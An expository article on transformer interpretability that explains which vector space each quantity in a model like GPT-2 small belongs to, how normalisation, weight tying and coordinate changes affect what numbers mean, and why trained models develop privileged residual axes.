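# Which Vector Space a Quantity Lives In When Analysing a Transformer

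## The spaces a transformer computes in

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), a stack of layers changes these vectors, and a last step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Interpretability is the study of what the intermediate vectors represent.

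The numbers a transformer computes belong to several different vector spaces. A vector space here is a collection of lists of numbers, all the same length, that we can add together and rescale. Two lists of the same length can belong to different spaces, depending on how the model uses them: which matrix produced each list, what the model adds to it, and which matrix multiplies it next. Mixing up spaces is easy because a program will compute the dot product of any two lists of the same length, whether or not the result means anything.

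GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny and old by current standards, but it is a convenient example because its weights are public and its parts have close counterparts in newer models. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page, the model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a maximum of 1,024 text positions, vectors of width 768, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Most of the field takes its notation from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats vectors as columns, so that a matrix acts on a vector from the left.

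### From a token to the residual stream

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) uses the prompt "She poured the milk into the" as an example because both "cup" and "glass" are likely to follow. Here each word counts as one token, so the prompt has six positions.

The first space is token space, where each token is a one-hot vector. In GPT-2, this vector is a list of 50,257 numbers, with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. Any two different tokens are equally far apart, so token space holds no information about meaning or spelling. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer counts a leading space as part of the token, so "Hello" has index 15,496 and " Hello" has index 18,435, and their vectors are as far apart as those of two unrelated tokens.

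The embedding matrix $W_E$, of shape 768 × 50,257, maps token space into the residual stream. Multiplying $W_E$ by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so programs just look the column up instead of multiplying. The two occurrences of "the" in the prompt, at positions 3 and 6, get the same column. GPT-2 then adds a vector that depends only on the position, which makes the results for the two occurrences differ. The position vectors come from a learned table, which the post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* describes as a 1,024 × 768 matrix. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained, and models that use the popular rotary method, bring in position only when computing attention, so their residual stream starts without a position vector.

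The residual stream in GPT-2 small is a 768-dimensional vector at each position, to which every attention head and MLP layer adds its output. No component overwrites this vector, though one can cancel part of it by adding the negative of that part. After the last layer, the vector at one position is the sum of a token vector, a position vector, the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and some constant bias vectors. All these terms belong to the same space because the model adds them together.

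### Attention heads and the two axes

An attention head moves information from one position to another. Each head has three small spaces of its own, for queries, keys and values, and in GPT-2 small each of them has 64 dimensions (768 divided by 12 heads). Three matrices of shape 64 × 768 map a residual vector $x_i$ into them:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The head takes the dot product of each position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern $A$, a 6 × 6 table for the example prompt, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The model therefore uses dot products between queries and keys of the same head, but never those between a query and a value or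 between keys of two different heads, although all these vectors have 64 entries.

What the head does with the pattern takes three steps in the account that Elhage and colleagues give. It computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position. It mixes the value vectors according to the pattern, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Then it maps the mixture back to the residual stream, $h_i = W_O r_i$, with an output matrix $W_O$ of shape 768 × 64. Put together:

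$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

The six residual vectors form a table with one row per position and 768 columns, one per feature. The pattern $A$ acts only along the position axis, taking weighted averages of whole rows and treating all 768 features alike. The matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ acts only along the feature axis, changing every row in the same way. The two operations can therefore be applied in either order. If position 2 gives weight 0.25 to position 1 and 0.75 to itself, then the head's output at position 2 is $W_{OV}(0.25\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2)$, which equals $0.25\,W_{OV}x_1 + 0.75\,W_{OV}x_2$.

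Elhage and colleagues write this with a tensor product (also called a Kronecker product), whose left factor acts on positions and whose right factor acts on features. The three steps become

$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity, meaning "leave this axis alone". The second equality holds because one can multiply the left factors together and the right factors together separately. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, spell the symbol out as an ordinary block matrix. Stack the six vectors into a single list of 4,608 numbers; then $A \otimes W_{OV}$ is a 4,608 × 4,608 matrix made of 36 blocks, and the block in row $i$, column $j$ is $A_{ij} W_{OV}$. Blocks with $j$ greater than $i$ are zero, since a position gets nothing from the positions after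 it.

In this formula, the head is linear only while $A$ is held fixed. $A$ depends on the residual vectors, so changing a word in the prompt usually changes both what the head moves and from where. To combine the heads, standard code joins the twelve 64-number mixtures end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix, which gives the same sum as using a separate output matrix for each head. The joined list has 12 × 64 = 768 entries, as many as a residual vector, but it isn't a residual vector. Its first 64 entries belong to head 1's value space and the next 64 to head 2's, so adding it to the residual stream would be meaningless.

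### MLP neurons, and the maps in one place

After the attention heads of a layer, an MLP (a small two-layer network) processes each position separately. A matrix $W_{in}$ maps the residual vector to neuron space, which in GPT-2 is four times as wide as the residual stream by default (Modular's tutorial page *Step 01*). The small model therefore has 3,072 neurons per layer. GELU, a nonlinear function, then acts on each neuron's value separately, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back into the residual stream.

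GELU acts on each coordinate separately, so the individual coordinates of neuron space matter in a way that those of the residual stream do not. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example of two matrices. If nothing stands between them, one can rotate the vector after the first matrix and undo the rotation in the second without changing any output. This no longer works when there is a coordinatewise function between them. The primer reserves the word "neuron" for the outputs of such a function.

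The maps between these spaces, in the order in which GPT-2 small uses them, are as follows.

| Map | Shape | GPT-2 small | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | $d \times V$ | 768 × 50,257 | one-hot token | residual vector |
| $W_P$ | $d \times$ positions | 768 × 1,024 | one-hot position | residual vector |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | $d_{head} \times d$ | 64 × 768 | normalised residual vector | query, key, value |
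| $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ | $d \times d$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | two normalised residual vectors | one attention score |
| $W_O$ | $d \times d_{head}$ | 768 × 64 | mixed value vectors | addition to the residual stream |
| $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ | $d \times d$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | normalised residual vector | addition to the residual stream |
| $W_{in}$ | $d_{mlp} \times d$ | 3,072 × 768 | normalised residual vector | neuron inputs |
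| $W_{out}$ | $d \times d_{mlp}$ | 768 × 3,072 | neuron activations | addition to the residual stream |
| $W_U$ | $V \times d$ | 50,257 × 768 | normalised final residual vector | logits |

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ each have 589,824 entries but rank at most 64. Because of the limit on $W_{OV}$, a single head can add to the residual stream only within a subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

### Why the unembedding does not undo the embedding

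The last matrix in the table, the unembedding $W_U$, gives one score per vocabulary token. These scores, called logits, live in logit space, which has 50,257 dimensions, one per token, just like token space. Despite its name, the unembedding doesn't simply take a vector back to token space, and the smallest possible model shows why.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers at all. It embeds a token and unembeds it immediately, so the whole model is one matrix product:

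$$T = W_U W_E.$$

$T$ is a 50,257 × 50,257 table whose column for a given token holds the logits for the next token. No attention head brings in information from other positions, so the model can use only the current token. It predicts best when each column approximates the logarithm of how often each token follows the current one. For example, the logit for "Obama" should be high in the column for "Barack". If $W_U$ were the inverse of $W_E$, $T$ would be the identity matrix, and the model would predict that every token is followed by itself. (This can't happen here, because a product that passes through 768 dimensions has rank at most 768.) Larger models keep this product as a "direct path" from the embedding to the logits, where it tends to supply the word-pair statistics that the layers don't.

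GPT-2 uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding, with $W_U = W_E^T$. This is called weight tying, and it saves many parameters. It does not make the unembedding an inverse of the embedding, and it would limit a model with no layers. Leaving normalisation aside, such a model's $T$ would equal $W_E^T W_E$, which is symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" and "Barack" after "Obama" would have to get the same logit. Any sensitivity to word order in a tied model must therefore come from its layers and normalisation.

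When a model has separate input and output embedding matrices, they diverge during training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.012 for the vectors as stored, 0.440 after the best rotation of one set onto the other, and 0.574 after the best linear map, so the two sets have related but quite different geometries. The researchers also aligned both sets with the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B, which was closer to the output vectors (0.719) than to the input vectors (0.525). They attribute this to early training, when the shared matrix receives much larger gradients from the output side. The two OLMo runs used different versions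 of the training data, which makes the comparison slightly less clean, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, another tied and untied pair, show the same tendency.

How much the distinction between $W_E$ and $W_U$ matters depends on the model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that still tie the two matrices, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that don't. An analysis that uses $W_E$ and $W_U$ interchangeably may work on GPT-2 but give meaningless results on a larger model that doesn't tie them.

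### Normalisation and softmax

Almost everything so far has been matrix multiplication and addition. Apart from GELU, which stays inside neuron space, two operations break the pattern.

GPT-2 normalises a copy of the residual vector with LayerNorm before each attention block and each MLP, and once more before the unembedding. The residual stream itself stays unnormalised until that last step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 coordinates from each one, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are linear operations, but the division is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the vector.

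This means that one can absorb most of the final normalisation into the unembedding. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes it out for both kinds. Let $w_t$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, $g$ the gain, $b$ the bias, $P$ the subtraction of the average and $\sigma(h)$ the divisor for the final residual vector $h$. Then the logit is

$$z_t = \frac{u_t^T h}{\sigma(h)} + w_t^T b, \qquad u_t = P(g \odot w_t),$$

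where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. (For RMSNorm, $P$ does nothing and $b$ is zero.) The vector that really scores token $t$ against the residual stream is $u_t$, and the stored row $w_t$ is only an ingredient of it. Even in GPT-2, then, the vector a token comes in with and the vector that scores it at the end differ by a gain and a subtraction.

The division by $\sigma(h)$ remains. If a head adds the same vector at two positions, and the divisor is twice as large at the second, the head's direct contribution to the logits is half as large there. Elhage and colleagues handle this by treating the divisor as a variable weight on everything that passes through a given normalisation. They acknowledge that contributions that went through different layers are then no longer easy to compare.

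Division also limits which logits the model can produce. After it, and before the gain and bias, every vector has practically the same length, $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ in GPT-2 small, so they all lie on a sphere. The steps that follow stretch, rotate and shift that sphere into an ellipse, so GPT-2 small could never produce most lists of 50,257 numbers as logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, compare the ellipse to the orbit of a comet, which is flat but lies in three-dimensional space. They tested the idea on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, after adjusting each model's outputs to fit the linear constraints of the others. Every output lay closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

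The other nonlinear step is the softmax, which the model uses inside every attention head and again at the end, to turn logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged. A single logit therefore has no meaning on its own, but the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. By default, TransformerLens (documented in *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*) shifts the unembedding so that the logits average zero, so its raw logits for GPT-2 may differ from Hugging Face's, although the probabilities match.

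Distances also differ between the two spaces. Raising the second logit in the example from 1 to 2 nearly doubles its probability, to 0.47, but the same increase for a token with a logit of −10 has no visible effect. Xu measured this mismatch in ten open models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. He took the 5% of directions in the final residual vector that the unembedding amplifies least, replaced the vector's component along them with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The logits moved less than under the random changes, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average, because the leading candidates tend to differ along these directions. A minority of texts accounts for much of that average, and the change in prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model.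 Still, a small change in the logits does not guarantee a small change in the predicted probabilities.

### Words with several meanings

Much of the confusion between spaces starts with terminology. "Embedding" can mean a column of $W_E$, the vector a token has before the first layer. In much of the literature, especially on the older model BERT, it means the residual vector at any layer. Elhage and colleagues avoid this usage because such a vector often carries information about other tokens too. "Embedding" can also mean one vector for a whole sentence, usually the final vector at one position or the average of the final vectors over all positions. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, a paper by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and others that Loftus and colleagues go through, uses "embedding space" to mean the space with one coordinate per vocabulary item, which is close to the opposite of the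 first meaning.

"Value" is almost as ambiguous. In an attention head, it means the 64-number vector $W_V x$, which changes with every input. In an MLP, it means a column of $W_{out}$, a usage that follows work by Geva and colleagues likening the layer to a memory with keys and values. The column contains 768 numbers, fixed once training ends, and a neuron adds it to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. "Value" can also have its ordinary numerical sense. "Key" likewise has different meanings in attention heads and MLPs.

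The word "token" is also used for both positions and vocabulary entries. In the milk example, "the token 'the'" might mean position 3, position 6, or the vocabulary entry they share. "The logit of the last token" might mean the score for "the" or the scores computed at position 6, where "cup" and "glass" should rank high. When a head "attends to a token", it attends to a position, and from the second layer on, the vector there may contain much information from other positions.

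A last source of confusion is whether vectors are written as rows or columns. Ferrando and colleagues, TransformerLens and many other code libraries use row vectors and multiply by matrices on the right, writing $xW$ where the column convention has $Wx$. This transposes every shape and product, so $W_E$ is 50,257 × 768, the head's matrix is $W_V W_O$, and the zero-layer model is $W_E W_U$. Some mistakes are easy to notice because the shapes don't match. But $W_{OV}$ is 768 × 768 in either convention, so using the wrong one swaps the directions a head reads from with the directions it writes to, without causing an error. The same problem affects the table $T$. In the column convention, the current token gives the column and the next token gives the row, while the row convention reverses this. Someone who confuses the two will look up the score for "Obama" after "Barack" and get the score for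 "Barack" after "Obama".

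## Labelling each quantity and finding which numbers have meaning

Labelling each quantity before using it helps keep the spaces apart. The label gives the quantity's space, its layer, position and attention head where these apply, and whether it is a writing or reading direction. A writing direction is a vector that a component or an experimenter adds to an activation (any vector the model computes as it runs). The columns of $W_E$, $W_O$ and $W_{out}$ are writing directions in the residual stream. A reading direction is a list of numbers whose dot product with an activation gives a score. The rows of $W_U$, $W_V$ and $W_{in}$ are reading directions. In GPT-2 small, each of these columns and rows has 768 numbers.

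A product of two matrices is valid when the matrix on the right returns the kind of vector that the one on the left takes. Elhage and colleagues multiply a later layer's input matrix by an earlier layer's output matrix to get "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. This is valid because the residual stream carries the earlier matrix's output to the later one. Multiplying $W_O$ from head 2 by $W_V$ from head 1 is not valid, although the shapes fit, because no vector goes from head 1's value space into head 2's output matrix. The shapes in $W_U W_V^T$ also fit, but its entries are dot products between reading directions, which the model never computes.

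The two square matrices of a head produce different kinds of output. $W_{OV}x$ is a vector that the head can add to the residual stream. $W_{QK}x$ is a reading direction, because its dot product with another residual vector gives an attention score. The product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ therefore makes sense when $W_{OV}$ comes from an earlier head and $W_{QK}$ from a later one, but $W_{OV}W_{QK}$ never makes sense.

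Two vectors should share a space and a role before we subtract them or take their cosine similarity. A reading direction and a writing direction in the same stream still have a meaningful dot product, which is the score that the written vector contributes. Their cosine similarity also requires an assumption about how to measure angles.

The label should include the layer, even though all layers share one residual stream. Subtracting the vector at layer 3 from the vector at layer 9 gives exactly what the layers in between added. But a reading direction that detects something at layer 3 may fail at layer 9, because those additions may have changed the vector's component along that direction.

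### A model with three tokens

The example model has tokens A, B and C, a two-dimensional residual stream, and one attention head with a one-dimensional value space. It has no MLP, position vectors or normalisation. The text is "A C", and the head at position 2 puts all its attention weight on position 1.

| Quantity | Numbers | Space | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of A, B, C | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | residual stream before the head | writing directions |
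| $W_V$ | (1, 0) | residual stream before the head | reading direction |
| Value at position 1 | 1 | the head's value space | activation |
| $W_O$ | (0, 1) | residual stream after the head | writing direction |
| Unembedding rows of A, B, C | (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, −1) | residual stream after the head | reading directions |
| Head's effect at position 2 | (1, 0, −1) | logit space | change in scores |

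The value at position 1 is the dot product of (1, 0) with A's embedding, which is 1. The head multiplies it by $W_O$ and writes (0, 1). At position 2, the residual vector goes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and the logits for A, B and C go from (1, 1, −2) to (2, 1, −3).

The vector (0, 1) exactly matches both B's embedding and A's unembedding row, so someone who searches the embeddings will report that the head writes B, while someone who searches the unembedding rows will report that it promotes A. The first description would matter for a later layer, which would receive B's embedding from the head just as if the token B had supplied it. The second describes the head's direct effect on the prediction. "Writes B" does not mean that B becomes more likely, and here B's logit stays at 1.

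Only one of the two matches survives a change of coordinates. If we replace every residual vector $(a, b)$ with $(a+b, b)$ and adjust the weights to compensate, the head writes (1, 1). B's embedding also becomes (1, 1), so it still matches, but A's unembedding row is still (0, 1), so it no longer does. The head still adds (0, 1) · (1, 1) = 1 to A's logit, so the dot product is meaningful, while the match with A's row depended on the choice of coordinates.

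Cosine similarity can change in the same way. If we stretch the first axis by 2, the embeddings become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). If we also halve the first entry of $W_V$ and of every unembedding row, all the logits stay the same. But the cosine between the embeddings of A and C rises from 0.71 to 0.89, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine its value.

### Which changes leave every output alone

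A function-preserving change of coordinates is a change to the weights that alters internal vectors but no output. If such a change can alter a number, that number depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Which changes are possible depends on the site in the model.

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix $M$ can change the basis of the residual stream without changing the model's output. Each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes $MW$, and each matrix $W$ that reads from it becomes $WM^{-1}$, so $M$ and $M^{-1}$ cancel whenever a component reads the stream. All layers must use the same $M$ because the model adds their outputs together. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives this rule for rotations and notes that most earlier work studied the freedom inside single attention blocks rather than this coupling across layers.

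**The residual stream with normalisation.** The divisor in RMSNorm depends on the vector's length. Stretching one axis changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and no adjustment of the weights can undo that. A rotation or reflection $Q$ keeps all lengths, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

*QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate the activations of existing models, which makes them easier to store with few bits. Multiplying all the writing matrices by one positive number also preserves the logits, because the normalisation divides that number out (apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero). If the toy model had RMSNorm, the stretch would change its logits, and the cosine would stay at 0.71 under every change that still preserves them.

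The learned gains complicate this because they act on individual coordinates, so one first has to merge them into the matrices that follow. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) lists only reorderings of the residual axes when the gains stay as separate parameters. Doubling one gain and halving the matching columns of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ changes nothing downstream, but it does change the cosines between outputs of the normalisation module, gain included, so those cosines are not well defined. Cosines between residual vectors taken before normalisation are still well defined.

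In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The remedy is to split the operation up, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does. In column notation,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Px) + b,$$

where $P$ subtracts the mean, $g$ is the gain and $b$ the bias. One can merge $P$ into the matrices that write to the stream, and $g$ and $b$ into those that read from it. GPT-2 then allows the same rotations as a model with RMSNorm. When computing cosines in the original GPT-2, it is best to subtract each vector's mean first. Otherwise the result depends partly on a component that every later layer ignores.

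**Value space.** Between $W_V$ and $W_O$, a head only takes weighted averages. Replacing $W_V$ with $\Lambda W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O\Lambda^{-1}$ therefore leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $\Lambda$. In the toy model, multiplying $W_V$ by 10 and dividing $W_O$ by 10 changes A's value from 1 to 10, but the head still writes (0, 1), so the length of a value vector has no meaning by itself. Each head has its own $\Lambda$. In many newer models, though, several query heads share one set of keys and values, and *GaugeQuant* (2026), another method for storing models with few bits, points out that these heads must also share the same $\Lambda$.

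**Query and key space.** For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-T}W_K$ preserves $W_{QK}$ and every attention score $q^Tk$, but can change the distance and angle between two keys. For a head of width 64, $\Lambda$ has 4,096 free entries.

Rotary position encoding reduces this freedom. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out what is left. Writing $R(t)$ for the rotation at position $t$, the score between a query at $t$ and a key at $s$ is

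$$(R(t)W_Q x)^T(R(s)W_K y) = x^T W_Q^T R(s-t) W_K y.$$

A change that preserves this score at every distance must commute with all the rotations. If each pair turns at its own speed, the only such changes rotate and rescale each pair independently. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 in total for a head of width 64. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also completely characterises the freedom of rotary attention, and finds that value space keeps its full freedom.

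Cosines between keys are still unreliable, because rescaling can change them without changing the attention scores. In a head of width 4, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Doubling the first pair of coordinates in every key and halving it in every query leaves all scores the same, but the keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0.89.

**Neurons.** With GELU, one can reorder the neurons, along with the rows of $W_{in}$ and the columns of $W_{out}$, without changing the output, but one generally cannot rotate or rescale them. With ReLU, which older networks often use and which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can also multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. This is one of the extra scalings that *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) mentions. Rotating the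 activations after the nonlinear function and undoing the rotation in $W_{out}$ also preserves the output. But as *GaugeQuant* notes, the weights cannot fully absorb that rotation, so the model would have to perform it each time it runs.

**Logits.** Logits are defined only up to a constant added to all of them. The constant can vary with the input, so one can add the same vector to every row of $W_U$. Adding (1, 1) in the toy model gives the rows (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 0). The rows of A and B, which were perpendicular, now have a cosine of 0.8, and C's row is zero. The head's effect on the logits changes from (1, 0, −1) to (2, 1, 0), but the differences between tokens stay the same. Comparisons should therefore use differences between unembedding rows, or the rows after subtracting their average.

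### Stating which changes a claim survives

Yao and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a standard for claims about representations. A claim has to specify four things:

- the kind of object it is about, such as a vector to add, a reading direction, a line or a subspace
- the procedure that extracts the object from the activations
- the changes of coordinates that count as mere redescription, which they call the equivalence group
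- the conclusion about the object

The procedure has to give the same object whether the researcher changes the coordinates before or after applying it, and the conclusion must be the same in both cases. The equivalence group has to include every function-preserving change at the site, and it may also include changes that the architecture doesn't allow.

In the toy model, the claim "the embeddings of A and C are similar" fails this test if "similar" means a cosine above 0.8, because stretching an axis changes the answer. The claim "the head's output for A equals B's embedding" passes because stretching an axis changes both vectors in the same way.

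Yao and colleagues then sort common quantities by the largest set of changes that each survives. Their table, regrouped, is as follows.

| Survives | Quantities | What the quantity relies on |
|---|---|---|
| any invertible linear change, plus a shift | rank and span of centred activations; whether one subspace contains another; dimension of the overlap of two subspaces; canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated combinations of coordinates in two sets of activations | linear relations only |
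| rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shift | cosine, angle and orthogonality of directions; principal angles and Grassmann distances between subspaces; the leading principal subspace (the directions of greatest variance); effective rank, participation ratio and rank above a relative threshold, which estimate how many dimensions carry the variance; intrinsic dimension; linear CKA, which compares the dot products that two models give for the same inputs; agreement on nearest neighbours | angles and ratios of lengths |
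| rotation, reflection, shift | norms and distances; size of an intervention; rank above an absolute threshold; Procrustes distance, which is what remains after rotating one set of vectors onto another as well as possible; reconstruction loss | a fixed unit of length |
| reordering and sign flips of the coordinates in a learned dictionary of features | penalties that push most of those coordinates towards zero | individual axes |

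In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, every quantity in the first two rows of the table has a definite value. A single norm has no definite value, because one could rescale the whole stream, but the ratio of two norms within the model does. In an unnormalised stream, in value space, and in query-key space without rotary positions, only the quantities in the first row have definite values. The cosines in the table are between directions, such as the difference between two activations. Shifting the activations would change the cosine between two raw activations, unless one subtracts the average activation first.

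A procedure with several stages can fail at any of them. SVCCA, an older method for comparing networks, discards the directions with little variance and then runs CCA. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect CCA alone, but stretching an axis can change which directions SVCCA discards first. Yao and colleagues find a subtler shift, from a vector to the line it spans, in a well-known study of how language models refuse requests. The study took the difference between two average activations, then ran one experiment that added this vector at full length and another that removed everything along its line. Only the first depends on the vector's length, yet the study presented both as evidence for one "refusal direction". Both experiments are legitimate, but they support slightly different claims.

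Their most useful case is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function can have different cosines between keys, and so lead KeyDiff to delete different tokens. Yao and colleagues propose a replacement:

$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^T\,\Omega\,(k_1-k_2), \qquad \Omega = \mathbb{E}[qq^T],$$

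where the average runs over the queries that actually occur. This distance is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key takes the other's place. Changes to queries and keys cancel in it, so equivalent weights always give the same deletions. The argument is mathematical, and it does not show that the cosine rule works badly in practice.

Meeting the standard often takes little work. For cosines in a normalised residual stream, the researcher can name the layer and explain how they handled the mean and the gains in one sentence. Inside attention heads, they can usually switch to $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$, the scores or the head's output. The standard is harder to meet when the method itself depends on lengths. For example, if a probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, its result is preserved only under rotations, even if the claim is only that some linear readout exists.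 How probes relate to steering vectors is a separate problem that also depends on the choice of inner product.

One objection is that a researcher studies one trained model, and that model's geometry is a fact even if other weights would have done the same job. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a fact is about that set of weights and the training that produced it, and that anyone who wants to generalise should show that it holds across random seeds and training runs. This is by far the most expensive of their requirements, since few groups can train a large model several times. Their reply also leaves open the empirical question of how much the seed and the training method matter in practice.

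### Where trained models favour particular axes

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This is unexpected if any rotation of the residual stream gives an equally good model, because individual coordinates should then have no special role. Elhage and colleagues described this in 2021 as the stream having no "privileged basis". Without one, a large feature should spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each.

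In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic looked for the cause using a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. To avoid relying on that threshold, they also computed kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The activations' kurtosis was far higher, and rotating them at random brought it down to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes aren't arbitrary, though a kurtosis of 3 wouldn't prove that they are.

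They tested two possible causes. The first was LayerNorm, which treats coordinates individually. They replaced it with a version that subtracts no mean and uses a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. The second was rounding, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. They kept the new normalisation and randomly rotated all the trained model's weights, which changed its loss very little.

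Rounding might still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation, and in the other, each read and each write had its own. Both performed about as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, though, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. With independent rotations, the tails nearly vanished. So the outliers seem to arise when all layers compute in the same coordinates, and the model doesn't need the outliers to work well.

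The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step in the direction (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis makes the step follow the gradient exactly. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient in either case. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam for this reason, but said they could not rule out another mechanism.

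*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the missing comparison, using GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters. The paper also introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam to the rotated gradient and rotates the resulting step back. Most of these models used a single gain and a modified softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can give little weight to every position. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better.

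| Optimiser | Change to the model | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | none | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | none | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | none | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | none | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |

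The top half of the table is strong evidence that Adam contributes to the outliers, since OrthoAdam removes them and performs almost as well. The last three rows show that the optimiser is not the whole explanation. Gains for individual coordinates brought the outliers back even with OrthoAdam, although removing those gains under Adam had not been enough to eliminate them. The effect of the ordinary softmax is more surprising, because a head's softmax favours no residual coordinate. A longer run at the same size partly explains it. With OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token, where heads tend to put their attention weight when nothing else is relevant, but only 20 at the other tokens.

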